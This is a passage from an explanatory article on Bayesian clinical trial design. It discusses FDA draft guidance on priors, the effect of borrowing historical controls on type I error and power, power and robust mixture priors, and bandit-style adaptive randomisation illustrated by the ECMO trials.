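The FDA therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial uses to reach its conclusion, from design priors, which generate the true effects in the simulations. Suppose the design prior gives half of the drugs no effect and the other half an effect of 0.2. With the favourable analysis prior, 20% of the drugs that succeed in their trials would have no effect, compared with 4.6% under a flat prior. But the favourable prior would also miss fewer useful drugs, so the share of all trials that reach a wrong conclusion would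 fall from 25% to 16%. The favourable prior is then the better choice unless approving a worthless drug is more than about 1.9 times as bad as missing a useful one.

Some trials have openly accepted a higher risk of type I error (finding a benefit where there is none) in exchange for more power. In *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, the designers of the Tigris trial explain their plan to use a prior based on an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. Both trials test PMX, a treatment that filters bacterial toxins from the blood. The designers acknowledge that, with a 95% threshold, their analysis has a greater than 5% chance of finding a benefit if PMX has none. They reject a 99% threshold because it would cancel the gain in power, and argue that such a prior has no advantage if controlling type I error matters most.

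The case is different if the sponsor borrows only control patients, who show how people do without the new treatment. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each of two groups, outcomes have variance 1, and an earlier trial supplies 100 more control patients. If today's control patients would do as well on average as the earlier ones did, adding the earlier data lowers the type I error rate from 2.5% to 1.6% and raises the power to detect an effect of 0.4 from 81% to 92%. But if better general care has improved outcomes by 0.2 since then, the old data make the new treatment look better than it is, and the type I error rate rises to 10.5%. An improvement of slightly more than 0.04 is enough to push it above 2.5%.

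Viele's article *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, published by a trial-design consultancy in November 2026, compares the decision whether to borrow historical control data to a choice between two operations. The first has a death rate of 2.5% for every patient. The second has a death rate of 0.5% for one type of patient and 4% for the other, and the surgeon can't tell the types apart. The better choice depends on how common each type is. Viele argues that someone who wants fewer worthless drugs approved may therefore prefer to borrow, although strict error control requires a limit that holds however much control outcomes have changed. The argument is good if large changes are rare, but the sponsor needs evidence that they are.

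### What the FDA draft accepts

FDA leaves room for both positions. A Bayesian success criterion usually has the form

$$\Pr(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c,$$

where $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and $c$ is the required probability. One option is to choose $c$ so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. FDA considers this suitable for complicated adaptive designs and for priors that express no relevant prior knowledge. Another is to interpret the posterior probability directly, so that $c = 0.98$ means accepting a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective. That requires a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence. A third option sets the criterion by weighing the harm from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one.

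According to *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), FDA had never proposed purely Bayesian operating characteristics before the draft guidance. But it had already accepted designs without strict error control. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues cite epilepsy trials that relied on historical controls, for which the type I error rate can rise to 100%. In 2022, FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis also used data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

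In the draft, FDA also advises against using type I error to measure how much a prior influences the result. It calls it inconsistent to treat earlier evidence of an effect as relevant and then judge the prior by assuming there is no effect. Instead, it suggests measures such as effective sample size, which expresses the prior's weight as a number of patients (100 in the worked example).

Sponsors still have to show what happens if the prior is wrong. FDA asks them to simulate a range of conflicts between the prior and the truth, including the case where the treatment has no effect in the patients studied, and to consider pessimistic design priors. After the trial, they should report how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. FDA also wants sponsors to set their criteria for selecting earlier studies before they search for them, so that they can't pick only the favourable ones.

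Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, recommends stronger safeguards. Trials should base informative priors on published research instead of individual experts' opinions, and translate each prior into the data it represents, so that readers can examine those data as critically as the trial's own. Oke also recommends that every report include an analysis without the informative prior. In the worked example, readers would then see that an average of 0.1 gives a 98.3% probability of benefit with the prior and 84% without it. Finally, Oke recommends that Bayesian results supplement conventional ones instead of replacing them.

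### Priors that can discount history

How much weight an earlier trial deserves depends on how similar it is to the new one. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* calls this the key practical difficulty. A medical device, for example, may change between generations, and doctors may get better at using it.

The simplest remedy is to give every historical patient less weight. A power prior does this by tempering the historical data and leaving the new data at full weight. But the sponsor fixes the discount in advance, so it stays the same even if the new results contradict the old ones.

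A robust mixture prior adjusts the discount automatically. In the version that Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014, part of the prior comes from the historical data and the rest is vague:

$$p(d) = w\,p_{\text{history}}(d) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{vague}}(d).$$

One can read $w$ as the probability that the earlier trial is relevant, and Bayes' rule updates it along with the other unknowns. If the historical part of the prior predicts the new data poorly, its weight falls and the vague part dominates.

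This works well when the conflict is large. Suppose $w$ is 0.5, the vague part is $N(0,1)$, and the trial again has 100 patients. The table shows the type I error rate for two historical averages, each from 100 patients.

| Historical average | Historical prior alone | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 3.8% |

If the earlier trial found an average of 0.5 and the new one finds exactly 0, the weight of the historical part falls from 50% to 1.4%. But if the earlier average was 0.2, the same new result raises that weight to 72%. This happens because the vague part spreads its probability over effects from about −2 to 2, so it gives a result near zero less probability than the historical part does, even though the historical part is centred on 0.2. New data can therefore increase the weight of a moderately wrong history when they should reduce it. In this case,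 the mixture has a power of 78% at a true effect of 0.2, so it loses some of the prior's benefit and still has some of its error.

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues find the same pattern in the trial with 40 children, this time with historical data from 40 adults, 12 of whom responded. The required posterior probability is 0.95. The error rates and power in the table follow from the number of responders each method requires.

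| Use of the adult data | Responders needed | Type I error rate | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior, half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Robust mixture, $w = 0.5$ | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The robust mixture has a higher error rate here than the power prior. Eleven responders out of 40 is close to the adults' response rate, so the mixture gives the adult data a weight above one half where the decision is closest. Raising the threshold to 0.98 restores the requirement of 13 responders and removes the advantage. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues chose adult data only slightly better than the 20% baseline because the problem is easiest to see in that case.

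FDA points out that methods like this protect against conflict but require more choices. The sponsor has to justify $w$, and in the example above the width of the vague part also matters, so the simulations should include moderate conflicts as well as extreme ones.

### When the prior affects who gets which treatment

In all these examples, the prior affects the conclusion but not the data. A trial that assigns half its patients to each treatment collects evidence on both regardless of the prior, so anyone can reanalyse the results with a different one. With response-adaptive randomisation, this is only partly true, because the prior can also influence how many patients receive each treatment. If it is too pessimistic about a treatment, the trial may assign too few patients to test that treatment properly, as can happen in a bandit.

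Bandit-based designs are attractive because they may give more patients in the trial the better treatment. Jacko notes that Thompson expected this to be important where data come in slowly or each patient's treatment matters a great deal. Later work focused on rare diseases, where a trial may include a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment. By 2019, a growing number of trials used these designs, mainly for cancers that doctors divide into small groups by genetic markers.

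The disadvantage is a loss of power. In the trial with two groups of 100, the power to detect an effect of 0.4 is 81%. If the design instead gives the better treatment to 180 of the 200 patients, 80 more patients receive it, but power falls to about 40% because the other group has only 20 patients. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, found that bandit designs gave more patients the better treatment than equal randomisation did, but often had much lower power. For trials with several new treatments, they proposed reserving a fixed share of patients for the control group and using a bandit rule only to choose among the new treatments.

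The best-known warning comes from a trial published in 1985, which compared conventional care with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, in newborns with respiratory failure. The investigators assigned treatments by drawing from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. Each survival added a ball for the treatment used, and each death added one for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional care and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. The design gave nearly all the infants what looked like the better treatment, but it left only one conventionally treated infant for comparison. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 infants was bound to die, an ordinary comparison would give a one in 12 chance that the death would be the conventionally treated infant's. Doubts persisted until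 the 1996 results of a British trial with equal allocation, in which 30 of 93 infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care.

Changes in recovery rates over time cause another problem. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and 30% of patients recover in the first half of a trial. In the second half, 50% recover because the hospital has started to admit healthier patients. The first 100 patients are split evenly between the treatments, but after some lucky early results the design assigns 80 of the next 100 to the new one. Ignoring the early luck, we would expect 55 of 130 patients to recover on the new treatment and 25 of 70 on the old one, or 42% against 36%. The new treatment looks better only because a larger share of its patients arrived in the second half. If the model assumes constant recovery rates, no choice of prior will fix this.

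Comparing only patients who joined in the same period removes this bias, but it leaves only 20 patients on the old treatment in the second half. Platform trials, which add and drop treatments over several years, have the same problem when they reuse earlier control patients. FDA cites two of them, GBM AGILE for brain cancer and Precision Promise for pancreatic cancer, which use a Bayesian model to try to account for changes over time. The comparison then depends on whether the model describes those changes correctly, so the simulations need to include changes that violate the model's assumptions.
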